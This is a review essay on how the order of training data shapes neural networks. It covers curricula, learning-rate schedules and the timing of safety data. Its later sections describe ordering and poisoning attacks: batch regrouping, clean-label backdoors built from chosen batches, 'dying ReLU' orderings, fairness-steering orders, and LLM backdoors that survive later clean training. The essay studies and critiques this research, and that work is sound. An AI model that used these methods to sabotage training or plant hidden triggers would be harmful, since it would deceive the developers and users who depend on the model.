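Early data can have a lasting effect too. A *critical learning period* is a stage, usually near the start of training, when what a network learns disproportionately affects its final performance. Achille and colleagues described the effect in 2019, and Pawlak (2025) replicated it in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*. Pawlak trained an image classifier first on badly degraded pictures and then on clean ones for 160 epochs. The network ended up less accurate than one trained only on clean pictures. Starting with a subset of 1,000 clean pictures also lowered final accuracy.

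Much of this primacy seems to come from the learning rate. In Pawlak's main set-up, the rate fell by 3% every epoch, so after 100 epochs each step was only about a twentieth of its initial size for the same gradient. Clean data introduced then could do little to undo what the network had already learned. When Pawlak reset the learning rate to its initial value, the harm from the small subset disappeared and the harm from degraded pictures shrank considerably.

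The remedy may work less well when the early problem affects only part of the data. Pawlak also degraded pictures from only some classes, such as one type of animal or vehicle. The network later confused those classes with others, but its overall accuracy could remain high enough to hide the problem.

Both experiments change something besides the order of examples. Degrading pictures changes the evidence itself, and starting with a subset means some examples are shown more often than others. The experiments show that early training can have lasting effects, but they don't show how much someone could achieve by rearranging a fixed dataset.

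### The same sums in four orders

*The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of order. The task was addition modulo 9973, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 9973. LeDoux trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on 300,000 pairs of numbers, about 0.3% of all possible pairs, and tested it on a million others.

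Four runs used the same pairs, starting parameters and training settings. In the first, LeDoux sorted the pairs so that the first number increased in steps of 99 (0, 99, 198 and so on, then 1, 100, 199 and so on). The second used one random order, repeated in every epoch. The third used a new random order in each epoch, which is the usual practice. In the fourth, LeDoux sorted the pairs by their answers.

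| Order of the training pairs | Epochs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strides of 99, same every epoch | 487 | 99.5% |
| One random order, same every epoch | 659 | 99.5% |
| Fresh random order every epoch | 5,000 | 0.30% |
| Sorted by answer, same every epoch | 5,000 | 0.01% |

With fresh shuffling, the network memorised the training pairs but hardly generalised. It failed even to memorise them when they were sorted by answer. Each batch then contained only eight or nine different answers, so every update pushed the network towards outputs that were wrong for the next batch, which had different answers.

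The clearest sign that order shaped the solution is inside the network. A network can solve this task by placing the numbers around circles, so that adding two numbers means adding two angles. With the stride order, the numbers from 0 to 9972 went round the strongest circle 101 times, a frequency of about one turn every 99 numbers, which matches the stride. This circle had become the strongest by the third epoch. The same frequency appeared in all six of LeDoux's runs, each with a different random starting point and sample of training pairs. Strides of 50 and 150 produced frequencies of 199 and 66, as dividing 9,973 by the stride predicts. No single example contains the stride, so the network must have picked it up from the sequence.

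The successful random order is more puzzling, because within any one epoch it looks like a fresh shuffle. LeDoux argues that repeating an order makes its small effects add up in the same direction from epoch to epoch, and that almost any fixed order of these numbers contains some frequency useful for the task. But a fixed order also keeps the same examples batched together. LeDoux didn't separate the effect of fixed batches from that of their sequence, which would require keeping the batches intact and shuffling only their order.

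### What the 85% figure means

LeDoux also estimated how much of the gradient depends on order. At chosen points in training, LeDoux averaged the gradient over the actual epoch, then went back to the epoch's starting parameters and ran three epochs with different shuffles. The direction of the average gradient over those three epochs doesn't depend much on any particular order. LeDoux counted the part of the actual gradient along that direction as content and the rest as ordering. The ordering part made up 83–89% of the gradient's squared length in all four runs.

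This doesn't mean that 85% of what a network learns comes from order. The share was 87% with fresh shuffling, which barely generalised, and it was highest, at 89%, with the order from which the network learned nothing. The ordering part includes all the accidental variation of a single epoch, most of which later epochs can cancel. Sweeney points out that a large share of the gradient at each step need not make a large difference to where training ends.

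The figure may also be too high, although LeDoux calls it a lower bound. An average of only three shuffled epochs contains some of their accidental variation, which makes the estimated content direction less accurate and the content part look smaller than it is. If the accidental parts of different shuffles are unrelated, a measured share of 87% under fresh shuffling corresponds to a true share of about 74%.

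### How far the result reaches

Order had a much smaller effect when the data were plentiful. LeDoux repeated the task modulo 97 with 2,500 pairs, 26.5% of those possible, and five random starting points for each order. The network generalised with the stride order, the fixed random order and fresh shuffling. The fixed orders took 230 epochs on average and fresh shuffling took 253. Weight decay pulls the parameters towards zero, which helps networks generalise on this task. When LeDoux weakened it, the fixed random order took 1,206 epochs and fresh shuffling took 1,776.

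A plausible reason is that a quarter of all the pairs is enough to determine the rule, whatever order they come in. With 0.3%, a network can fit the training pairs in many ways that fail on new ones, and order has more influence on which solution it learns. But the network for the smaller task also had fewer layers and was trained in smaller batches, so the amount of data may not explain the whole difference.

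The evidence for the two successful orders is good. Within 700 epochs, the network generalised from five of six random starting points with the stride order and from all six with fixed random orders. LeDoux ran the other two orders from only one starting point each. The experiment shows that order can determine whether a network generalises within a given amount of training, but fresh shuffling might have succeeded with more time or different settings.

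Modular addition is also an unusually favourable case, because its solutions are built from regular cycles and a fixed order of the numbers can supply such a cycle. The order of sentences or photographs may have no such match with what a network needs to learn from them. The successful runs also repeated the same order hundreds of times, whereas large language models typically train on most of their text only once or a few times. LeDoux expects the underlying mechanism to operate in larger models, but leaves open whether anyone could control it in a network learning thousands of features at once.

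## How much do curricula and data schedules change what a model learns?

LeDoux's stride order suited one arithmetic task. Most attempts to find a helpful order are based on the more general idea that learners should see easy material before hard material. A *curriculum* is an order or schedule of training data chosen to help learning. Bengio and colleagues proposed *curriculum learning* for neural networks in 2009. *Beyond Random Sampling* (Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) explains that they hoped to train models faster and get a better final model. Research on curricula also helps show what a hostile order could do, because it measures how much order can change models of realistic size.

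### Scoring examples and setting the pace

A curriculum needs a score for each example and a rule for how quickly the score rises. Zhang and colleagues compared six scores for text, including its length in tokens (words or parts of words), the variety of its vocabulary, a standard readability formula, and how far a compression program can shrink it. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) used the age at which people usually learn the words, how common the words are, and the variety of verbs. Other curricula rank text by quality instead of difficulty.

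The simplest pacing rule sorts the whole training set from easy to hard. Another splits the data into ten equal groups by difficulty and draws from each group in turn. Under *linear pacing*, every group supplies a tenth of the training. Under *quadratic pacing*, harder groups supply more, so the hardest supplies about a quarter and the easiest less than 1%. Sorting a fixed set of examples changes only their order, but quadratic pacing also changes which examples the model sees, so it is partly a form of selection.

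*When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2021) compared different orderings across thousands of experiments. According to LeDoux's summary, curricula helped only marginally on clean data when training ran to convergence. Most of the benefit came from changing the size of the training set during training, which affects how often a model sees each example. LeDoux objects that the examples were shuffled within each stage, so the comparison couldn't measure the effect of a fixed sequence.

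In *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, the model typically goes through a huge, untidy collection only once, so it doesn't see an example again if that example arrives too early to be useful.

### Sorting the same text

Zhang and colleagues trained models with 0.5 billion parameters on a fixed set of 10 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted by one of the six scores. With five of the scores, sorting gave higher benchmark accuracy than shuffling for roughly the first 4 billion tokens, but most of that lead had gone by the end. Sorting by vocabulary did best, with a peak accuracy 1.8% above the shuffled model's, reached in 17.9% fewer steps.

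An early lead of this kind can come from selection, because a model halfway through a sorted set has been trained on only the easier half. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took the text that came before the best point in some of their curriculum runs, shuffled it and trained new models on it. These models did better than the original shuffled baseline but worse than the models trained on the same text in curriculum order, so both selection and order had contributed.

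The gains lasted better when a curriculum served as a warm-up. After the sorted stage, Zhang and colleagues trained the model on another 10 billion tokens in random order. It finished 2.6% ahead of a model trained on shuffled text throughout. Starting the second stage from the best point of the sorted stage, instead of its end, increased the lead to 3.5%, but that model skipped the last of the sorted text.

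Elgaar and Amiri trained models for much longer, on 300 billion tokens, using the same passages in random order or sorted by one of their three scores. The models had 14 million to 410 million parameters. In those with up to 160 million, the output layer deteriorated late in training when the order was random, but not when it was sorted. The difference had almost disappeared at 410 million parameters, and a more limited comparison at 1 billion also showed only small effects.

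Order also changed particular skills. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one type of question construction by about 9 percentage points on average, though not in the largest of these models. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on expressions such as "at least" and "at most" by about 14 points. Reversing the verb-variety order removed much of its accuracy advantage. But sorting also changed when each kind of source appeared in training. The word-frequency order, for example, put more computer code early and more general web text late. So although order caused these effects, difficulty may have had little to do with them.

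### Why the best place for good data depends on the learning rate

Developers often save their best data for the end of pretraining, so that the model has less time to forget it. The learning rate is usually low by then, which limits how much the model can learn from that data. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this conflict in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted from lowest to highest quality, and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks:

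| Learning rate | Shuffled | Best data last |
|---|---|---|
| Falls gradually throughout | 49.1 | 49.7 |
| Stays high, then falls near the end | 50.6 | 50.3 |
| Constant, with the last six saved models averaged | 49.9 | 51.0 |

The learning rate is usually lowered to smooth out the noise of individual updates. Averaging the last few saved models also does this, without shrinking the updates from the best data. In the last row, order alone makes a difference of about one percentage point. Luo and colleagues report a gain of 1.64 points from combining sorted data, averaging and a milder fall in the learning rate, but they compare this with shuffled data under a conventional schedule, so order accounts for only part of the gain.

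In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) tested more directly how the position of data in training matters. They trained ten models with 610 million parameters on 50 billion tokens. Each model received the same 5 billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of training. In one set of runs, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of the steps. The code-rich text worked best when placed before the drop, even though the model's loss fell fastest just after the drop.

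Bergsma and colleagues can predict the best position in advance. Their method relies on AdamW's weight decay, which slightly shrinks all the parameters at every step. The final parameters are therefore a weighted sum of all the updates, in which update i has the weight

ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) × (1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ)

where η is the learning rate at each step, λ is the strength of the weight decay and T is the last step. The first factor favours updates made at a high learning rate. The others reduce an update's weight at every later step. With a constant learning rate, the last update has the greatest weight. If the rate falls to zero, the last updates have almost none and the peak comes earlier. The full method also discounts early updates, because a gradient computed early in training is less relevant to the final model.

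This may explain why the developers of Llama 3, a family of language models, found that ending training on mathematics problems clearly helped the version with 8 billion parameters but not the one with 405 billion. Bergsma and colleagues calculate that the larger model's final phase lasted only about three updates, at a learning rate already close to zero.

They also tested their approach on a model with 3.9 billion parameters that had already trained on 900 billion tokens. They trained it on a further 18 billion tokens, inserting 1.3 billion tokens of mathematics-rich text either halfway through or at the end. Inserting the text halfway through worked better at all three learning rates they tried, though the differences were small.

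*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) found that changing the learning-rate schedule can reverse which data order works better. A model with 630 million parameters trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion tokens that included a fixed amount of mathematics. When the learning rate fell throughout this second stage, the final loss on mathematics was lower if the mathematics started earlier, mixed with web text. With a constant rate, the loss was lower if all the mathematics came in one block at the end. The same reversal occurred in a model with about 3 billion parameters. In all 19 sets of runs that varied when the rate began to fall, the best results came from keeping it high when the mathematics arrived and lowering it only near the end.

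The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar pattern when developers raised the share of curated text in the last 10% of training. This helped when the learning rate only started to fall at that point, but slightly hurt when the rate had been falling gradually from the start and was already down to about an eighth of its peak. The extra curated text also changed the overall mix, so this isn't a test of order alone.

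A manipulator would need to know the learning-rate schedule as well as the data. With the schedule and the optimizer's settings, they could use Bergsma and colleagues' method to estimate which positions in the training order most influence the final model.

### Safety data and poison, early and late

Timing also seems to matter for data meant to make a model safer. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The safety data included harmful text rewritten to explain the danger and examples of refusing harmful requests. They added this data from the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Until they added it, the models saw only safe text.

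When the models generated text in the ordinary way, those that started receiving the safety data after 20% or 60% of training were often the safest. A second method of generating text used a tag that the researchers had added to harmful passages in the training data. The program dropped any draft if the model gave the tag a high probability of coming next. This method, by contrast, worked best when the tagged data was included from the start of training, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what the tag meant.

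An earlier start also meant more safety data, so the experiment changed both timing and amount. Sam and colleagues argue that amount can't be the whole explanation, since the models with the most safety data weren't consistently the safest. But amount alone could still explain that result if a moderate amount works best regardless of timing. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give models the same amount of safety data at different times.

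Attackers can poison training data to plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) scattered 250 poisoned documents at random through the pretraining data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. That was enough to make every model produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

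They then resumed training a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, though it needed more of them when each batch contained many. Souly and colleagues suggest that a backdoor needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and packing the examples together leaves fewer such updates. If so, someone who found poison already in a dataset could strengthen its effect by spreading it over more batches, without adding any.

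Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. The speed depended on how the researchers distributed the poisoned data, but they tested only three distributions and drew no general rule from them. Their conclusion about the number of examples in fine-tuning covers only data in random order, so how much the examples' position matters remains an open question.

Early poison can also survive later clean training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data. In models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, the more effective of two poison designs left a backdoor that survived three stages of clean training. The backdoor rarely worked right after pretraining, so a test at that point could have missed it. The models hadn't yet learned the chat format in which they would later receive requests, and the backdoor emerged once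 clean training taught them that format.

All these experiments add or rewrite data, which someone who controls only the order can't do. They still suggest that such a person could change how strongly a model learns harmful material already in its training set, and how much of it the model retains.

### Choosing the order from gradients

An order can also come from the gradients themselves, with no score for difficulty or quality. Mohtashami, Stich and Jaggi (2022), in *Characterizing & Finding Good Data Orderings for Fast Convergence of Sequential Gradient Methods*, measure an order by how far its early part departs from the average:

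imbalance after k examples = size of the sum of (each example's gradient − average gradient) over the first k examples

The imbalance is always zero after a full epoch, but how large it gets during the epoch depends on the order. If the one-parameter model is at 0 and has 100 examples of target −1 and 100 of target +1, showing all the −1 examples first brings the imbalance to 100. If the two kinds alternate, it never exceeds 1, and in a random order it is typically about 7 halfway through. Mohtashami and colleagues prove that the guaranteed speed of training improves as the largest imbalance shrinks. They also designed a program that looks for orders with a small imbalance. In some image-classification tests, the program improved accuracy by more than 14% over random reshuffling.

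Calculating every example's gradient before each epoch would take a lot of compute. *GraB*, which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids this by reusing gradients from earlier epochs to build the next order step by step. According to LeDoux, it provably converges faster than random reshuffling and has brought practical gains on image and language tasks. It changes only the order of the examples, each of which still appears once per epoch.

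How much a good order helps depends on the problem. Rajput, Lee and Papailiopoulos (2021), in *Permutation-Based SGD*, prove that for some one-parameter problems, training converges exponentially faster with the best orders than with random ones. For some problems with more parameters, no order can achieve this. They also propose a method called FlipFlop, which reverses the previous order in every second epoch. Early examples lose influence during an epoch, so the reversal gives each example a similar total influence over two epochs. Suppose a one-parameter model trains on two examples, with targets +1 and −1, at a learning rate of 0.1. Repeating the same order eventually leaves the parameter about 0.053 from the correct value of 0 after each epoch. With FlipFlop, the distance is about 0.0055.

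### Machine teaching

In *iterative machine teaching*, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2017, a teacher knows which parameters she wants the learner to reach. At each step, she picks the example that will bring the learner closest to them. For SGD, she can calculate the result of an update in advance:

new distance² = old distance² − 2 × learning rate × (gradient · gap) + learning rate² × (length of gradient)²

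The gap is the learner's current parameters minus the target parameters, and the dot product measures how far the gradient points in the same direction as the gap. The middle term favours examples that move the learner towards the target, and the last term penalises steps so large that they overshoot. The calculation doesn't require the target to be good for the learner, so an attacker can use the same method with harmful target parameters.

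Such a teacher can usually repeat some examples and ignore others, which makes her much more powerful than someone who can only reorder them. In the earlier one-parameter example with a learning rate of 0.5, reordering the two examples can move the parameter from 0 towards 1 only as far as 0.25, while using the +1 example twice moves it to 0.75.

Choosing the best example at each step would also work badly for someone who can only reorder the examples. They would use the +1 example first because it moves the learner closer to 1, but then they would have to use the −1 example, which would leave the learner at −0.25. Because they can't leave anything out, they have to plan the whole sequence, including where to put the examples that work against them.

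## What have attacks on training order achieved?

Finding the most harmful order exactly would take too much computation for a real training set, so in 2021 Shumailov and colleagues instead sorted the examples by how badly a second, smaller network was doing on them. Regrouping individual examples in this way reduced image classifiers to guessing. Rearranging whole batches also seemed to do serious damage, but an experiment in their appendix suggests that order was not the main cause.

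### How the attack works

The attacker's code sits between the stored data and the network under attack, the *target*. It could be in the disk, the operating system, the storage software of a data centre or the routine that draws random batches. Shumailov and colleagues point out that for large models, different parties may control these components. In the "white-box" version, the attacker can compute the target's loss directly. In the "black-box" version, the attacker can't see the target at all and knows nothing about the data beforehand.

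During the first epoch, a black-box attacker passes the batches to the target in their original random order and saves copies to train a surrogate model of the target. From the second epoch on, the attacker sorts the saved batches or examples by the surrogate's loss and feeds the sorted data to the target. The surrogate trains on the same sequence, which keeps its rankings up to date.

Ideally, the attacker would choose the order that makes the order-dependent term as harmful as possible, but that requires gradients and curvatures for the whole dataset. The loss takes much less computation and can indicate gradient size, because an example that a network gets badly wrong usually has a large gradient, while one it gets right has a gradient close to zero. Shumailov and colleagues accept that this rule of thumb may not hold for every loss function.

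They tried four orderings. With six batches, numbered from the lowest loss (1) to the highest (6), these would be:

| Ordering | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Low to high | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| High to low | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Oscillating inward | 6, 1, 5, 2, 4, 3 |
| Oscillating outward | 4, 3, 5, 2, 6, 1 |

Sorting from low to high resembles an ordinary curriculum, so the direction of the sort can't be the only difference between a helpful order and a harmful one.

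It matters more whether the attacker sorts whole batches or individual examples. In *batch reordering*, the attacker moves whole batches without changing their contents. In *regrouping*, which Shumailov and colleagues call batch reshuffling, the attacker sorts the individual examples and cuts the sorted list into new batches, so that one batch contains only easy examples and another only hard ones.

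### Why regrouping is stronger

A random batch of 32 contains both easy and hard examples, so its average gradient tends to resemble that of any other batch. The spread of the batch averages is smaller than the spread of the individual gradients by a factor of √32, or about 5.7. An attacker who can only reorder whole batches therefore has much less variation to exploit.

Shumailov and colleagues make this more precise for a model with one parameter, many updates and normally distributed gradients. Sorting the gradients from largest to smallest is certain to increase the average order-dependent term if

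spread of gradients ÷ average gradient ≥ √π × (largest curvature ÷ smallest curvature − 1)

where the spread is the standard deviation. Suppose the largest curvature is 1.5 times the smallest, which makes the right-hand side about 0.89. If the individual gradients have a spread of three times their average, an attacker who sorts single examples meets the condition easily. For random batches of 32, the ratio falls from 3 to about 0.53, and the guarantee no longer applies. The attack might still work without the guarantee. Nor does a larger order-dependent term necessarily mean lower accuracy, so the result explains why regrouping is stronger but doesn't predict how much damage it does.

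### What happened to accuracy

The main experiments used two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 with ten classes and CIFAR-100 with a hundred, and a collection of news articles called AGNews. For CIFAR-10, the target was ResNet-18, a standard image network, and the surrogate was LeNet-5, which is much less accurate. Each range below covers the four orderings and gives the accuracy on test data of the best version of the network from any point in training:

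| Training data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal random order | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Whole batches reordered | 78.2–79.7% | 51.5–54.0% | 90.4–91.8% |
| Examples regrouped | 26.1–31.0% | 18.0–31.4% | 56.5–89.2% |

In the fuller set of runs in the appendix, reordering lowered accuracy by about 10 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 18 to 25 on CIFAR-100. It made almost no difference on AGNews.

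The figures for regrouping understate the damage to the image networks because they describe each network's best version, which always came from the first epoch, when the attacker was only observing. Once the attack began, accuracy stayed close to chance (about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100) for almost all the remaining epochs.

On AGNews, three of the four orderings caused drops of 25 to 34 points, but oscillating inward caused a drop of less than 2. That ordering ends each epoch with examples whose loss is mid-range, which may be the most typical ones. The other three end with the hardest examples, the easiest, or a mixture of the two. If recent data affects the network most, as the forgetting experiments suggest, ending with typical examples would do the least harm.

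The attacker didn't need to see the target model. Black-box regrouping worked about as well as the white-box version, even though the surrogates were much weaker networks. According to Shumailov and colleagues, the attacks work as long as the surrogate learns something, it doesn't settle on a solution immediately, and the learning rate is high enough.

The last condition may matter for the CIFAR-10 results. The target network was trained with Adam, an optimizer with memory, at a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times the usual default. Since the order-dependent term grows with the learning rate, a more usual rate might have made the network less vulnerable. But an unusual optimizer setting can't fully explain the attacks' success, because the CIFAR-100 target used SGD, for which 0.1 is a common choice, and reordering reduced its accuracy even more.

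### Was it the order or the frozen pictures?

Image networks usually train with *data augmentation*, in which the program randomly crops or rotates each picture slightly every time it comes up. Over 100 epochs, a network trains on about 100 versions of each picture, which makes it harder to memorise any one of them.

In the main experiments, a side effect of the attack was that the network stopped seeing new crops and rotations of each picture. The attacker stored the cropped and rotated pictures from the first epoch and replayed them in every later epoch. The attack program kept requesting new batches from the training pipeline but discarded them, so the attacked network saw a single version of each picture 100 times. By the definitions used here, this is selection as well as reordering, because the attacker withheld all the later versions.

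In an experiment described in an appendix, the attacker took fresh data in every epoch and then sorted it. Reordering whole batches had little effect in this setting, and in some cases accuracy improved. This is probably the most important result for judging the attack, because most of the damage disappeared even though the attacker still sorted the data.

Frozen augmentation is a good candidate for the missing cause. On CIFAR-10, the networks trained on reordered batches classified over 99% of their training pictures correctly, compared with 95.5% under normal training, but did worse on new pictures. One would expect a network that sees the same copies again and again to memorise them better and generalise worse. On AGNews, which had no random crops or rotations to freeze, reordering did no harm even with replayed data.

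The evidence doesn't settle the matter, though. Taking fresh data changed both the crops and which pictures shared a batch, and either change could explain the difference. The AGNews experiment also used a much simpler network. A direct test would be to store the first epoch's batches and replay them in random order. If accuracy still fell from 90% to about 79%, the malicious order would have contributed nothing. Shumailov and colleagues don't report such a run, so their figures for reordering combine the effects of order and replay.

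Whether an attacker can freeze the augmentation depends on what they control. Someone who controls only the disk couldn't, because they supply the original pictures and the training program crops them afterwards. Their result would probably be closer to the one in the appendix.

Replaying frozen pictures can't by itself explain why the regrouped networks fell to chance accuracy, because the reordered networks also trained on frozen pictures and still reached 78% or more on CIFAR-10. The additional damage must come from putting similar examples into the same batch and arranging those batches by loss.

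Sorting the data can disrupt training even in a model with only two parameters. Shumailov and colleagues fitted a straight line to points scattered around y = 2x + 17, updating the slope and intercept after each point. With points in random order, the line settled at the best fit. When they sorted the points by error, the slope and intercept kept swinging around the right values. Using batches of four points reduced the swings enough for the line to converge, while a learning rate ten times higher made them much larger. The effect comes from order alone and behaves as the theory predicts.

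### One bad epoch

To test what an attacker could do with only brief control of the data, Shumailov and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 during the tenth epoch and left the data in random order for the rest of training. Replaying stored pictures for one epoch out of 100 should have little effect, so frozen augmentation is a less plausible explanation here.

A single epoch with whole batches ordered from low loss to high left the network about three points less accurate even at epoch 100. The most damaging order put pictures of only one class in each batch. It wiped out most of what the network had learned, and recovery took a long time. This resembles LeDoux's failed run with sums sorted by answer. Sorting by class doesn't require a surrogate either, since the labels are enough.

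The three-point gap is less certain than the collapse, because two runs with different random orders normally differ somewhat. The error bars show how accuracy varied between batches rather than between complete runs, so we can't use them to estimate how much of the gap is due to chance. Still, an effect that lasts 90 epochs is surprising, given how quickly networks can forget individual batches.

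### Backdoors from untouched pictures

An attacker normally plants a backdoor by altering the training data, for instance by adding a mark to some pictures and labelling them all as cats. Shumailov and colleagues produced a similar effect with clean pictures and correct labels.

The attack works because a network learns from a batch only through the batch's gradient, which is an average over the examples, and quite different batches can have similar averages. The attacker works out the update that doctored pictures would cause, then looks for a batch of real pictures that would cause roughly the same update. In the experiments, the attacker drew 300 batches at random for each update and used the best match.

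The match can only be approximate. An attacker could in theory reproduce any update if the gradients of real examples varied in every direction in parameter space, but 50,000 pictures provide at most 50,000 independent directions, and an image network can have millions of parameters. The attack's success therefore depends on how well a rough imitation works.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on VGG16, another standard image network, after ten epochs of normal training on CIFAR-10. They then fed it ten attack batches and counted how often it assigned test pictures with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class. One trigger was a flag-like pattern over the whole picture, and the other was a set of nine white lines across the top. The ranges cover three batch sizes:

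| Attacker's access | Flag-like trigger | White-line trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Can see the target model | 69–91% | 22–34% |
| Uses a surrogate | 49–68% | 16–18% |

The best attack came close to an ordinary backdoor. It made the network choose the attacker's class 91% of the time, compared with over 99% for a backdoor made with doctored pictures and about 10%, which is chance with ten classes, for a network with no backdoor. The best attack's success rate varied a lot with the class the attacker chose, with a standard deviation of 13 points. The white-line trigger worked poorly, especially without access to the model. Both triggers altered about 30% of the picture, so a person looking at it would probably notice.

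The attack left accuracy on normal pictures almost unchanged, at 78–83% compared with 80–82% for networks trained on random batches. This makes it harder to notice than regrouping, which ruins the network for everyone. The same technique can also make a network misclassify one particular picture. This took three to five attack batches on two networks, about ten on a third, and about 50 on VGG16.

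These backdoors don't show what order can do by itself, because the attacker could also select pictures, using the most suitable ones repeatedly and leaving out the rest. An attacker who had to use every picture once would be more constrained, because at any given parameters the gradients of all the pictures add up to the same total however they are grouped. If some batches push towards the backdoor more than average, the rest must push less. The attacker could save the most useful batches for the end and hope that training stops before the network forgets them. The 2021 experiments don't measure how much of the 91% would remain under that restriction.

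### Trying to silence neurons

A more recent attack targets a known weakness of *ReLU units*, which many networks use. A ReLU unit passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs zero for a negative one. If a unit's input is negative for every training example, its gradient is also zero, so it may never recover. Engineers call this a dying ReLU. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to cause this by choosing which examples a network sees first.

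The attacker needs full access to the model and its training data. They start by choosing the first example from a pool of 5,000. For each candidate, they train a temporary copy of the network on it and add up the weights in a chosen layer. They keep the candidate with the lowest total, because lower weights make negative inputs more likely. They repeat the search for second place, third place and so on, and put the remaining examples after the chosen ones.

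This takes a lot of computation. In the procedure Li and colleagues describe, every trial restarts from the original network and replays all the examples chosen so far. Choosing 100 examples takes about 25 million updates of temporary networks if each example counts as one update. Saving the network after each choice would avoid most of this work, but the attacker would still have to test nearly 500,000 candidates.

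They tried the attack on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing:

| Examples placed first | Accuracy after one epoch | Accuracy after five epochs |
|---|---|---|
| None chosen | 92.96% | 95.93% |
| 20 | 93.02% | 95.39% |
| 50 | 92.73% | 95.67% |
| 75 | 91.95% | 95.27% |
| 100 | 92.06% | 95.04% |

With 100 examples, the network made 89 more mistakes on the 10,000 test digits after five epochs. The largest gap was 1.68 percentage points, after the second epoch with 75 examples. All the attacked networks kept learning, so the effect was modest at best.

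The effect may be smaller than it looks. Li and colleagues ran each condition once, with the same random seed, and reported no statistical tests. After five epochs, placing 50 examples first did less harm than placing 20, which suggests that chance variation is not much smaller than the effect. It would be useful to compare the effect with the spread of results from many ordinary shuffles. They also measured accuracy but not the number of silent units, so it isn't clear that dying ReLUs caused the drop in accuracy.

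The same researchers did far more damage by adding data. They generated 200 synthetic pictures, all labelled with the same digit, and mixed them into the training set. In most cases, accuracy after five epochs was only about 86–88%, even though the learner shuffled everything. The drop in accuracy was roughly ten times that from the ordering attack, but it was caused by the new evidence rather than by the order.

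### Accuracy for different groups of people

An attacker may want a network to work well on average but badly for one group. Manipulating the training order seems to be more effective for this than for making the network fail in general. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on tasks such as predicting from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000.

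Their main measure of unfairness averages two gaps between women and men, one in how often the network correctly identifies high earners and the other in how often it mistakes other people for high earners. This measure varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random choices, while overall performance hardly varied.

To find the cause, Ganesh and colleagues trained 50 networks with different starting parameters but the same sequence of random orders. Their unfairness scores rose and fell almost together from epoch to epoch, with an average correlation of 0.94. When the networks had the same starting parameters but different orders, the correlation was 0.04. The data order therefore caused nearly all the variation. Tests on two other datasets gave similar results.

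Small groups were the most affected. High-income women were the rarest group in the data, and the share of them for whom the network's predictions changed during training was almost twice that of any other group. In such a small group, a few predictions that flip from right to wrong can lower accuracy a lot with little effect on overall accuracy.

The most recent batches had the most effect on a network's fairness. Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 saved networks with different training histories and trained them further on the same sequence of batches. The networks' unfairness scores quickly became similar. All the networks became fairer when the sequence came from the end of an unusually fair epoch, and less fair when it came from an unfair one.

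This gave the researchers a simple way to steer a network. Suppose a training set includes 400 women with high incomes and 600 with lower ones. To make the network fairer, they could put 200 of the lower earners early in the epoch and end with batches split evenly between the two groups. To make it less fair, they could put 200 of the high earners early and end with batches containing one high earner for every three lower earners. Both orders use the same data, and each person appears once per epoch.

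Training converged networks for one epoch in the balanced order made them about as fair as established methods for reducing bias did. One epoch in the hostile order increased the bias, even when Ganesh and colleagues combined it with one of those methods. A method that adjusts to the network's current errors limited this increase but didn't prevent it. Overall performance changed little at these ratios, though more extreme ratios reduced it noticeably.

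This is the clearest example of order-only manipulation of a neural network towards a specific goal. The attacker needs only labels and group membership, not a surrogate model or gradients. An auditor checking the make-up of the training set would find nothing wrong. The attacker must control the order near the end of training, because another epoch in random order would probably undo most of the effect.

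That last point casts doubt on an earlier example from the team behind the 2021 attacks. In a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a computer-security blog, they imagined a company that wants a secretly sexist credit-scoring system. It collects representative data but starts training with ten rich men and ten poor women, and the resulting bias persists. The post offers this as an illustration, and the 2021 paper doesn't test it. The results of Ganesh and colleagues suggest that later batches would overwrite the effect of those first 20 people, so the company would do better to put them last. The opposite could be true if the learning rate fell so quickly that the last batches had little effect.

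### Follow-up work and large language models

Few people have worked on this kind of attack. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) knew of only two earlier attacks that exploited randomness in machine learning, one that reordered batches and one that manipulated random data augmentation. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026), which surveys more broadly why training needs secure random numbers, still cites the 2021 paper and the work on group fairness as its examples of attacks on the choice of batches.

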